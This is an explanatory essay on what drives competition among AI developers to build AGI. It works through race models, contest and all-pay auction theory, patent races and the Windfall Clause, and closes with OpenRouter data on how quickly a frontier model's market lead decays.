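# What determines how strongly AI developers compete to build AGI

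## What the question asks and how race models represent it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that build AI at or near the highest level of capability. By September 2026, industry leaders such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about AGI's arrival, and some of the labs were asking for a slowdown.

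People commonly describe this competition as a race. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry, defines the term as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first, in which the first team gets all or most of the benefits. LessWrong's *AI Racing* instead emphasizes that each company or government has an incentive to advance even when all would be better off if none did. A developer is racing if it moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals' progress did not matter. Moving fast simply because customers pay for better products is not enough to make it a racer. A developer shows restraint when it chooses to move more slowly than it could.

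How hard each developer races may well depend on its incentives, its funding and the payoff it expects. But "motivated to compete" and "payoff" both need narrower definitions before any evidence can bear on this claim.

### Entering, spending and cutting safety

Motivation to compete is how much money, time or safety a group will give up to improve its position against rivals. It can affect whether the group enters the race, how much it spends once it has entered, and how much safety it sacrifices for speed. These three are often correlated, but there are good reasons to consider them separately.

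Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entry to learn for free from their rivals' experiments, so a firm may stay out for now even if it expects a large payoff. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

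*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. In an invented example, a firm values a safe win at 10 and a catastrophe at −30, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever gets there first. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out yields 0 if AGI is safe and −30 if there is a catastrophe, which averages −12, so the firm enters.

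A developer's budget is decent evidence of how much it spends on competing but poor evidence of how much safety it gives up. In the same model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, a richer firm may be able to both go faster and take more care.

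### What a race model contains

Economists built race models for patents long before anyone applied them to AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces that literature back to 1979. Every race model has players, choices for each player, a payoff for each outcome and an assumption about what the players know. The analyst looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

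*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) followed a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and a firm's past speeds add up to its capability. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur at a given moment if none has occurred yet. When the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, but permanent joint pacing by two equally capable firms is not, at least among equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of play.

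Such a model has no variable called "motivation". The analyst sets the players' payoffs and derives their conduct, which may mean entry, speed or safety, depending on which choices the players have. The equations don't specify what the payoffs consist of, so the same model could describe a government and a company that want quite different things. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes two prizes that AI developers might seek. One is profit from automating valuable mental work. The other is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world.

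### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which is also one of the simplest. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

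The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. If e = 0, the team does not mind whose AI succeeds, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

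Why would anyone cut safety, when a disaster destroys the winner's prize as well? Suppose no team knows any capability, its own included, and all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain from winning instead of losing is es. The cut therefore brings an expected benefit of εes/μ. It also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/n. The two balance at

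s = μ/(en),

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 under full enmity without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, but as high as 0.5 if enmity is 0.4.

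Between these cases lies the one in which each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Putting numbers into the formulas for all three gives the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
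| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. A higher μ also reduces it, because when capability counts for more, skimping on safety gives a team less of an advantage. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, at e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

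The model's most famous result is that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. Extra knowledge does not always add danger, though people often overstate the result. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only about itself and 42 percent when everyone knows everything.

The 2013 result also depends on the rule that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The race's decisiveness is how much a small lead raises that chance. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically,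 and decisiveness determines which effect is larger. Nobody has a good estimate of decisiveness for real developers, so citing the 2013 result as a reason for secrecy requires an assumption about how much luck matters.

The model fixes the size of the prize at 1, which hides how changes in the payoffs affect behaviour. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise shrinks the winner's and the losers' payoffs by a common factor, which has no effect on behaviour, but it also narrows the difference between them, which makes teams safer. Suppose the winner gives half the prize to causes, and the teams regard funding those causes as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.9 then falls to an effective 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.25 raises its safety from 0.28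 to 0.5. Conduct in this model therefore depends on the prize gap, the difference between what a group gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. A bigger AGI prize would not change behaviour if the losers' payoff grew in the same proportion.

The model has no separate variable for funding. Bova and colleagues describe a team's capability as reflecting its talent, money and other resources, but the model assigns capability at random, and teams cannot raise more money to increase it. The number of teams is also fixed, so no team decides whether to enter. Of the ways a team can show its motivation, the model includes only sacrificing safety.

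The model may mislead even there. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by Bostrom on the same subject, includes an objection from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. Consumers might reward careful companies. Safety and capability might also help each other, if the useful systems turn out to be those that work closely with people over long periods. If Brundage is right about that, a developer could compete harder by being safer, and the s in c − s has the wrong sign.

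### Bostrom's list

Nick Bostrom gave a broader account in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. There the severity of a race means the extent to which competitors put speed ahead of safety, and it depends on factors such as:

- how close the race is
- how much capability matters relative to luck
- how many competitors there are
- whether the teams are pursuing different approaches
- how far the projects share the same aims

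Bostrom adds that competitors' beliefs about these factors matter too. A project that has no rivals but does not know this can behave as if it were in a race.

A close race limits what developers can do to make their AI safe. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives the example of a control method that needs six more months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with a rival just behind it may lose the lead by doing so, possibly to someone less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

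The list omits funding and the size of the prize. Shared aims come closest to payoff, since they affect how much a group loses when a rival wins. The omissions prove little, because the words "such as" leave room for other factors and the list concerns safety, not entry or spending. Still, most of the listed factors describe the state of the race or what competitors believe about it, and these could differ greatly between two developers with equal budgets and equal prizes.

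### When "payoff" explains everything

The simple answer, that motivation depends on payoff, becomes true by definition and predicts nothing if "payoff" is widened to cover every motive. A founder may pursue AGI out of patriotism, dread of a particular rival or a wish to be remembered. If each of these counts as a payoff, then payoff explains the founder's conduct, but it would equally have explained the opposite conduct, since a founder who stayed out must have put a higher "payoff" on a quiet life.

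This can easily happen with enmity in the model above. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and no information, and an observer sees each of them choose a safety level of 0.5. The formula then implies an enmity of 1. A safety level of 0.8 would imply an enmity of 0.625, and a level of 0.25 would imply an enmity of 2, which means that the teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention such hatred but set it aside. Some value of e fits almost anything the teams do. An observer who infers enmity from safety and then uses it to explain safety is reasoning in a circle.

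Developers' behavior is a poor guide to their motives. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on a 2017 workshop in Tokyo, point out that a race may develop whether the participants want to help humanity, dominate an economy or cut development costs. Developers' behavior also doesn't show that racing benefits them, since they could be wrong about their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for developers, even on selfish grounds.

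The claim can be tested only if researchers measure payoff separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Laboratory games separate the two most cleanly, because the researchers set the payoffs. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe always earns more within the round, but a company that has often chosen it runs a higher risk of losing all its earnings, including the prize, at the end of the race. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and players do not know which round will be the last.

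*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a game of this kind, early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which participants' attitudes to risk could not explain alone. This is some evidence against a theory in which the stakes and a taste for risk alone determine behaviour. It is weaker evidence against a theory of expected payoff, because a player who falls behind has a smaller chance of the prize and may have good reason to gamble. The most informative comparison is between players who choose differently despite being in the same position with the same money at stake.

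For real developers, the measures are rougher, such as what customers pay for a better model, what investors pay for a share, and what a company expected to earn before it decided how much to spend. They are still good enough to test the claim. The claim would be in doubt if developers with similar prospects and funds competed with very different intensity, or if a large fall in expected profit left their spending and safety standards unchanged. It would also be in doubt if a developer changed its speed because its beliefs about a rival's intentions had changed, while its odds and prize stayed the same.

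Some behaviour that seems to conflict with profit-seeking can be explained by it. A firm that races towards an AGI it expects to be harmful may be choosing the smaller loss, as in the example with −6 and −12. A chief executive who calls for regulation while spending billions may want common rules because they would ease the pressure from rivals, which is how Bueno de Mesquita reads such calls. Profit would be a much weaker explanation if a developer slowed down alone while it had money and a rival close behind.

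## The prize and what extra effort buys

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cannot raise money or decide how much of it to spend. Economists study that spending decision with models called contests. Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest as a game in which agents spend money or effort before anyone gets the prize, and their spending determines each agent's chance of getting it. The losers do not get back what they spent. Lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying and patents are all examples.

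### How much each group spends

Suppose that N groups compete and that each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A group that spends 20 billion dollars out of a total of 100 billion has a 20 percent chance. The winner gets W and each loser gets L, so the prize gap, V, is W − L. If a group spends x and its rivals together spend S, it can expect

L + V · x/(x + S) − x.

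The group gets at least L whatever happens, gets V on top if it wins, and pays x either way.

Another dollar of spending costs a dollar and buys a slightly larger share of the total. Differentiating x/(x + S) shows that the chance of winning rises by S/(x + S)² per extra dollar. The group should keep spending as long as V times this increase is more than a dollar, and stop when

V · S/(x + S)² = 1.

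In equilibrium, identical groups all spend the same amount. The rivals' spending, S, is then (N − 1)x and the total is Nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1, and therefore

x = V(N − 1)/N².

In a race between four developers, the winner might receive $500 billion and each loser $100 billion. The difference between winning and losing is then $400 billion, so each developer spends $400 billion × 3/16 = $75 billion. Each has a one in four chance of winning, so its average payoff is $200 billion before costs and $125 billion after them.

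At 75 billion each, none of the four developers would gain by spending more or less. If each spent only 50 billion, one of them could spend another billion and raise its chance of winning from 25 to about 25.4 percent, which is worth about 1.5 billion. If each spent 100 billion, another billion would bring in only about 0.75 billion, so each would want to cut back.

Now suppose each loser's payoff rises to 300 billion, perhaps because the second-best AGI also sells well. The table compares this race with the original and with one in which the winner's payoff rises too.

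| Winner gets ($bn) | Each loser gets ($bn) | Prize gap ($bn) | Each group spends ($bn) | Each group expects after costs ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 75 | 125 |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 37.5 | 312.5 |
| 700 | 300 | 400 | 75 | 325 |

Raising only the losers' payoff more than doubles the expected payoff and halves spending. The last two races offer almost the same expected payoff, yet groups spend twice as much in one as in the other. Expected payoff alone is therefore not enough to predict how hard a developer will compete.

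### Who enters

Expected payoff matters more for whether a group takes part. In this contest it equals L + V/N² after costs, and a group will enter if that is more than it could earn elsewhere. Suppose each of the four developers could earn 150 billion by using its money and staff for something else. If losers get 100 billion, a race among four is worth only 125 billion to each and a race among three about 144 billion, so only two enter, and each spends 100 billion. If losers get 300 billion, all four enter and each spends 37.5 billion. The larger consolation prize doubles the number of racers and cuts total spending from 200 to 150 billion.

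This assumes that a group has to enter to receive the losers' payoff. If AGI makes everyone richer, including companies that never tried to build it, then the payoff from staying out rises by as much as the losers' payoff, and nobody has a new reason to enter.

Groups may also misjudge how much their effort improves their chances of winning. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) model players who overestimate the effect of their own effort. In their model, more overconfidence always attracts more entrants. It also raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, but lowers effort when overconfidence is high. A field full of overconfident founders could therefore have many competitors who don't compete especially hard.

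*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys of laboratory experiments in which players spent more than the equilibrium amount. In some experiments the players together spent more than the prize was worth, and in one of these this happened most often when the prize was small, which is hard to explain by the prize alone. The formula is therefore better for predicting whether a change in the prize gap will raise or lower spending than for predicting how much a developer will spend.

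Spending also doesn't always rise in proportion to the prize. It does in the simple contest, where four groups together spend three quarters of the prize gap whether the gap is 4 billion or 400 billion. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. There, a small award attracts less spending than it is worth, and a large enough award attracts more.

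### Decisiveness

In the model so far, a group that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. In a real race the advantage could be much larger or smaller. Contest theorists allow for this by raising each group's spending, x, to a power r, which measures how decisive spending is. A group's chance of winning is then its x^r divided by the sum of x^r for all the groups. If r = 0, money makes no difference. If r = 2, the group that spends twice as much as its rival wins four times in five.

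A 1 percent increase in spending raises x^r by about r percent, so an extra dollar does r times as much for the chance of winning as it did before. Equilibrium spending grows by the same factor:

x = rV(N − 1)/N².

With r = 0.5, each of the four developers in the original example would spend 37.5 billion, the same as with r = 1 and a prize gap half as large. If developers double their budgets, an outsider cannot tell from the budgets alone whether the prize gap or decisiveness has doubled. The amounts customers and investors have paid for a lead offer some evidence about which one changed.

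Corchón's formula also includes the cost of a unit of effort. If the price of computing halves, each group buys twice as much and spends the same amount. Cheaper chips can therefore speed up a race even if the budgets, the prize and the number of racers stay the same.

Spending can rise with decisiveness, r, only up to a point. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that the groups' gains from competing shrink as r rises and disappear once r reaches N/(N − 1), where N is the number of groups. For four groups this happens at r = 4/3, when each spends 100 billion and together they spend the whole prize gap of 400 billion. They would be better off if they could all agree to spend a tenth as much, since each would still have a one in four chance of winning.

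### All-pay auctions

At the extreme, the highest spender is certain to win. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls such contests perfectly discriminating and gives the all-pay auction as the standard example. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, but only the highest bidder wins anything.

Suppose two equal developers face a prize gap of 400 billion. No pair of fixed budgets is stable. If one developer plans to spend 100 billion, the other will spend slightly more to win, and the first will then want to raise its own budget. Once budgets reach 400 billion, a developer does better by spending nothing, but then its rival can win with a token budget, and the bidding starts again. In equilibrium, each developer is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 400 billion. A budget of b billion then wins with probability b/400, so its average return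 only equals its cost. Each developer spends 200 billion on average, so their combined spending averages 400 billion, the entire prize gap.

A developer spends less when its rival is weaker. Suppose the weaker developer needs two dollars to make the progress that the stronger one makes with one. The weaker developer will never spend more than 400 billion, which buys only as much progress as 200 billion does for its rival, so the stronger developer never needs to spend more than 200 billion. In equilibrium, the stronger developer spends 100 billion on average, half of what it spent against an equal, and makes an average net gain of 200 billion. The weaker developer stays out half the time and breaks even on average when it competes. A third developer that needed four dollars for every one of the leader's would always stay out, because any budget would cost it more than its slim chance of winning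 was worth.

All-pay auctions drive out weaker groups because the highest bidder wins, with no role for luck. A small budget gives a weak group a small chance of winning when luck matters but almost none when it doesn't, so in an all-pay auction the group has to match the leader or give up. If it gives up, the leader can reduce its effort too. Two developers with the same prize gap can therefore compete fiercely or hardly at all, depending on how evenly matched they are.

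### An all-pay contest for AGI

In 2019, Naudé and Dimitri used an all-pay contest to study a race for AGI. Bova and colleagues note that this model leaves out safety. It does, however, allow for the possibility that nobody succeeds. A team's chance of building the dominant AGI is

a · x/(b + x + y),

where x is its own spending and y is its rival's. The number a is the best chance that the team's technology allows, and b represents the difficulty of the research. Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will spend up to the point where it would lose money on average.

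Suppose the prize is $100 billion, b is $8 billion, and a is 50 percent for the stronger team and 40 percent for the weaker one. A team breaks even when the two teams' total spending equals a times the prize, minus b, which is $42 billion for the stronger team and $32 billion for the weaker one. The stronger team therefore spends $42 billion, and the weaker team stays out because it would lose money by spending anything.

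Naudé and Dimitri call this break-even level the competition coefficient. They conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that the number of serious contenders, which they put at about half a dozen, is unlikely ever to be very large. Taken literally, however, their result implies that only one team competes unless several tie for the highest coefficient. This does not match the current industry, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all racing.

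Their results on teams' intentions are more relevant. If the stronger team cares about profit instead of winning, it stops spending when an extra dollar no longer pays for itself, long before its expected profit falls to zero. This leaves room for the weaker team to enter, since it still wants to win at any affordable cost. In equilibrium, the stronger team spends $8 billion and the weaker one $24 billion. Total spending falls from $42 billion to $32 billion, and the chance that anyone builds AGI falls from 42 to 34 percent. The change in the stronger team's aim causes all of these differences, because the prize, the technology and the costs stay the same.

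#### Prizes along the way

Naudé and Dimitri also add an intermediate prize for building something valuable that falls short of a dominant AGI. If this prize is worth 20 billion and the stronger team has at best a 50 percent chance of winning it instead of the main prize, the team spends 52 billion rather than 42 billion.

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, the intermediate prize gives a team another reason to spend, because its chance of winning that prize rises with its spending. In the earlier, simpler contest, a better payoff for losers halved spending, because a loser receives its 300 billion however little it spent, so the payment only makes losing less painful. Revenue from today's AI models is probably a mixture of the two. A developer that loses the race to AGI may keep its customers, but it had to build good models to win them.

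The same prize can also lead developers to behave very differently depending on how close they think it is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which developers earn 4 at every step and the first to finish gets 10,000. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, but each may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize works out at 100 per step, compared with revenue of 4. Unsafe development then takes over unless the risk of a setback is above about 78 percent, even though developers would all do better if they were all safe whenever the risk is above 33 percent. If the race takes far more than 10,000 steps, the revenue matters more than the prize, and safe strategies win out at a 60 percent risk.

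#### Taxes and public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri want governments to tax AGI and to buy AI innovation themselves. The tax rate would be higher for less friendly, more dangerous systems. In the numerical example, a 50 percent tax on the prize would cut the stronger team's spending from 42 to 17 billion, and at 84 percent or more the team would spend nothing. A government could therefore discourage a race without banning it, if the team could not move elsewhere. They accept that taxing AI would ultimately require countries to coordinate, but think this is less urgent while only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research.

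The case for procurement is weaker. Governments would buy advanced AI under contracts that include safety requirements, and would encourage teams to work together. These contracts would also be an intermediate prize, which in the model raises spending and makes AGI more likely. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this and say it makes public control more urgent. But because teams in the model do not choose how safe to be, it cannot show that the safety requirements would make up for the extra speed.

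### Patent races

Much of this follows older work on patents, which give the first firm to invent something the exclusive right to it. In 1979, Glenn Loury modelled firms that each make one large investment in research. A bigger investment gives a firm a higher chance of success at any given moment. With more rivals, each firm invests less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are looking for it. Similarly, in the simple contest with a prize gap of 400 billion, going from two groups to eight lowers each group's spending from 100 to 44 billion but raises the total from 200 to 350 billion.

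How a firm responds to more rivals depends on whether it commits its research spending upfront or pays as it goes. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that if firms pay as they go, and stop paying when somebody wins, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. AI developers commit to data centres years ahead but can adjust spending on salaries and training runs as they go. So we can't tell from theory alone whether another competitor would make OpenAI or Google spend more or less.

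Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also in 1980, found that competition for a patent can make research faster than is best for society, because each firm ignores the loss its success causes the others. In a version of their model without luck, only one firm does research, but the threat of entry forces it to spend until its profit is gone. That firm resembles the lone team in Naudé and Dimitri's model. A developer without visible rivals may therefore not be free to slow down.

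Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled how firms in a race behave once one is ahead. In their 1985 model, where luck plays no part, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up and lets the leader finish at its own pace. Their 1987 model adds luck, and in it the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

The prize gap explains why laggards reduce their effort. Suppose two groups compete for 400 billion dollars in a best-of-three contest, and each stage works like the simple contest above. If each has won one stage, they each spend 100 billion on the last one and can expect to gain 100 billion after costs. If one group instead leads by one stage to nil, it gets 400 billion by winning the next stage and an even contest worth 100 billion by losing it, a gap of 300 billion. The laggard gets that even contest by winning and nothing by losing, a gap of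 100 billion. The leader therefore spends about 56 billion on the stage and the laggard about 19 billion. Winning the stage is worth much less to the laggard because it would still have to pay to compete in the last one.

The two groups spend about 256 billion on average over the whole contest, well below the value of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total effort stays below the prize's value in any such contest that can end after a finite number of stages.

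A laggard in these models can only change how much it spends, but an AI developer that has fallen behind can also cut safety, which costs it nothing up front. Fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices in the laboratory race described earlier, so a laggard too discouraged to match the leader's budget may still be dangerous.

### The Windfall Clause

If the gap between what the winner and the losers get drives competition, developers could weaken that competition by agreeing in advance to share the winnings. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of any extreme profits, such as profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. The proposal's main purpose was to spread the benefits of AI.

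"The Windfall Clause" sketches a schedule that works like income tax brackets. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. In the paper's example, a firm that makes 5 trillion dollars in profit in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion, would owe about 488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit.

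This particular schedule would do little to slow a race. Suppose the 500 billion dollars in the four-developer example is a year's profit, and the world economy produces 120 trillion a year. The winner would owe only 3.8 billion. Even if the developers placed no value on the donations, each would reduce its spending only from 75 billion to 74.3 billion.

In the model by Bova and colleagues, larger pledges reduce enmity much more. If the winner in the earlier example pledged a tenth of the prize instead of half, enmity would fall from 0.9 to 0.83 rather than to 0.5. If the firms sign before they know who is ahead, they have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety. They may still gain by doing so, because a disaster would leave them with nothing and the pledge removes the temptation to risk one. In the main example, they gain as long as they regard the donations as no more than about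 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

A smaller pledge is enough if the firms already know who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and regards the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, a pledge of about 56 percent makes full safety its best choice and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.89. Bova and colleagues also find that firms usually stand to gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm can hold out while others sign.

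These results assume that each firm is a single decision-maker that loses whatever it gives away. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* disputes this assumption. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of the winning company gets a tenth of the profits. A clause that donates half the profits cuts that share to a twentieth, but management may get to decide where the donated half goes. A chief executive with strong political views might well prefer the clause. Rival chief executives, meanwhile, would lose some of the profits they might have received as ordinary shareholders in the winner. The clause could therefore widen the prize gap between chief executives even as it narrowed the gap between their companies.

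The essay suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance. If all the firms named the same ones, they would have much less incentive to race. O'Keefe and colleagues describe independent trusts that could distribute the money, but a trust would answer the objection only if management could not choose its purposes or trustees.

Enforcement is a separate difficulty. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* considers how an English court would respond if a developer broke its promise before the profits arrived. A judge might dismiss the windfall as remote speculation and award very little. The developer could also sell its technology to a company that had not signed, and a court would not undo a sale to a buyer acting in good faith. Breaking the promise replaces a certain payment with some chance of paying the same amount or less, plus legal fees, so a profit-seeking developer would usually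 break it. Rivals who foresee this will treat the prize gap as unchanged and race as hard as before.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise several of these problems themselves. Investors might prefer companies that have not signed, giving an advantage to less public-spirited developers. A firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to defeat the courts. Firms are most willing to sign while a windfall seems remote, because the expected cost is low, and signing becomes less attractive as the windfall becomes more likely. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of the 2060 windfall, they put the expected cost at about 649 million dollars in present value. They cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to cap its investors' profits as a precedent for the clause, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

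## What a lead has been worth in the AI market

In the models above, developers compete because winning is worth more than losing. Nobody has won the race to AGI, so nobody can check that assumption directly. But developers have sold AI models for several years, and their sales show how much customers will pay for a better one, and for how long.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from nearly every major company. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings to reconstruct the weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Weights don't wear out, so when a version loses customers, they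 have usually switched to something better.

### How quickly customers leave

The study's frontier versions were in the top tenth for capability when they were released. After a four-week launch period, the typical version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks and 96 percent in a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of the revenue in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released a successor and rivals released new models.

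To see whether capability could explain such losses, Zhang and colleagues combined many benchmark results into a single score for each version. They measured it in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread among the models on sale. They then compared the market shares of different versions in the same week, using the equation

ln(s/s₀) = θk − λ ln p + other terms.

Here s is a version's share, k its capability and p its price, while s₀ is the combined share of free, small and unidentified models. The other terms account for differences such as speed and the developer's reputation. The estimate of θ, customers' sensitivity to capability, is 2.74, so one extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's share, relative to s₀, by about 15. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a lead of one standard deviation is about a year's progress.

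If a version stays the same while everything else on sale improves by g a year, it loses share at a rate of

θ(1 − s)g.

A typical frontier version had 1.6 percent of the market in its first year, which gives a fall in share of 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year. A log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm, so after a year the version keeps e^−2.78, or about 6 percent, of its original share.

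The figure of 2.78 is a prediction. The researchers also directly measured how much share other products took from versions still on sale after a year, and got 2.56. Their central estimate is higher, at 3.2, because it also allows for versions that developers withdrew sooner.

| What loses ground | Log points a year | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier version, predicted by the formula | 2.78 | 6% |
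| A frontier version, measured loss to other products | 2.56 | 8% |
| A frontier version, central estimate | 3.2 | 4% |
| A frontier version's share of programming use | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| A frontier version's share of role-play use | 1.2 | 29% |
| A developer's lead in capability | 0.5–0.7 | 50–61% |

Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, or about two thirds when the researchers defined the frontier by comparing each version only with that week's other new arrivals. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, and price cuts explain almost none of the loss. The researchers had to estimate this split statistically, because rivals released comparable models more than once every two weeks and the effects of single releases overlap. A version's losses in the eight weeks after a rival's release did not depend on how good the new model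 was. The formula did better when the researchers applied it to 12 kinds of use. On average it predicted the rate of decline well, but it wrongly predicted a decline in translation, where versions lost no share.

When a market grows, a version's share can fall much faster than its revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the version earned only 8 percent less at the end of the year. But OpenRouter grew faster than the industry. If the market had grown only as fast as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

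OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, since many use it for that purpose. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly. The study therefore shows how much a lead is worth among customers who can easily leave, who are the ones a new competitor would seek first.

### Why developers keep releasing

A developer keeps its position much longer than any of its models does. When a release put a developer ahead of its leading rivals, its average lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The revenue it gained did not measurably decline within the year, although that estimate is imprecise. Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other company in 106 of 116 weeks by repeatedly replacing its models.

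A developer with 27 percent of the market, about the average for the three largest, would start losing share at 2.07 log points a year if it stopped releasing models and its rivals did not. If all developers of proprietary models stopped together, each would at first lose share about a quarter as fast, to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That loss would speed up as the open-weight models gained customers, if they kept improving at their previous pace. Most of the commercial cost of stopping therefore comes from rivals that keep releasing models.

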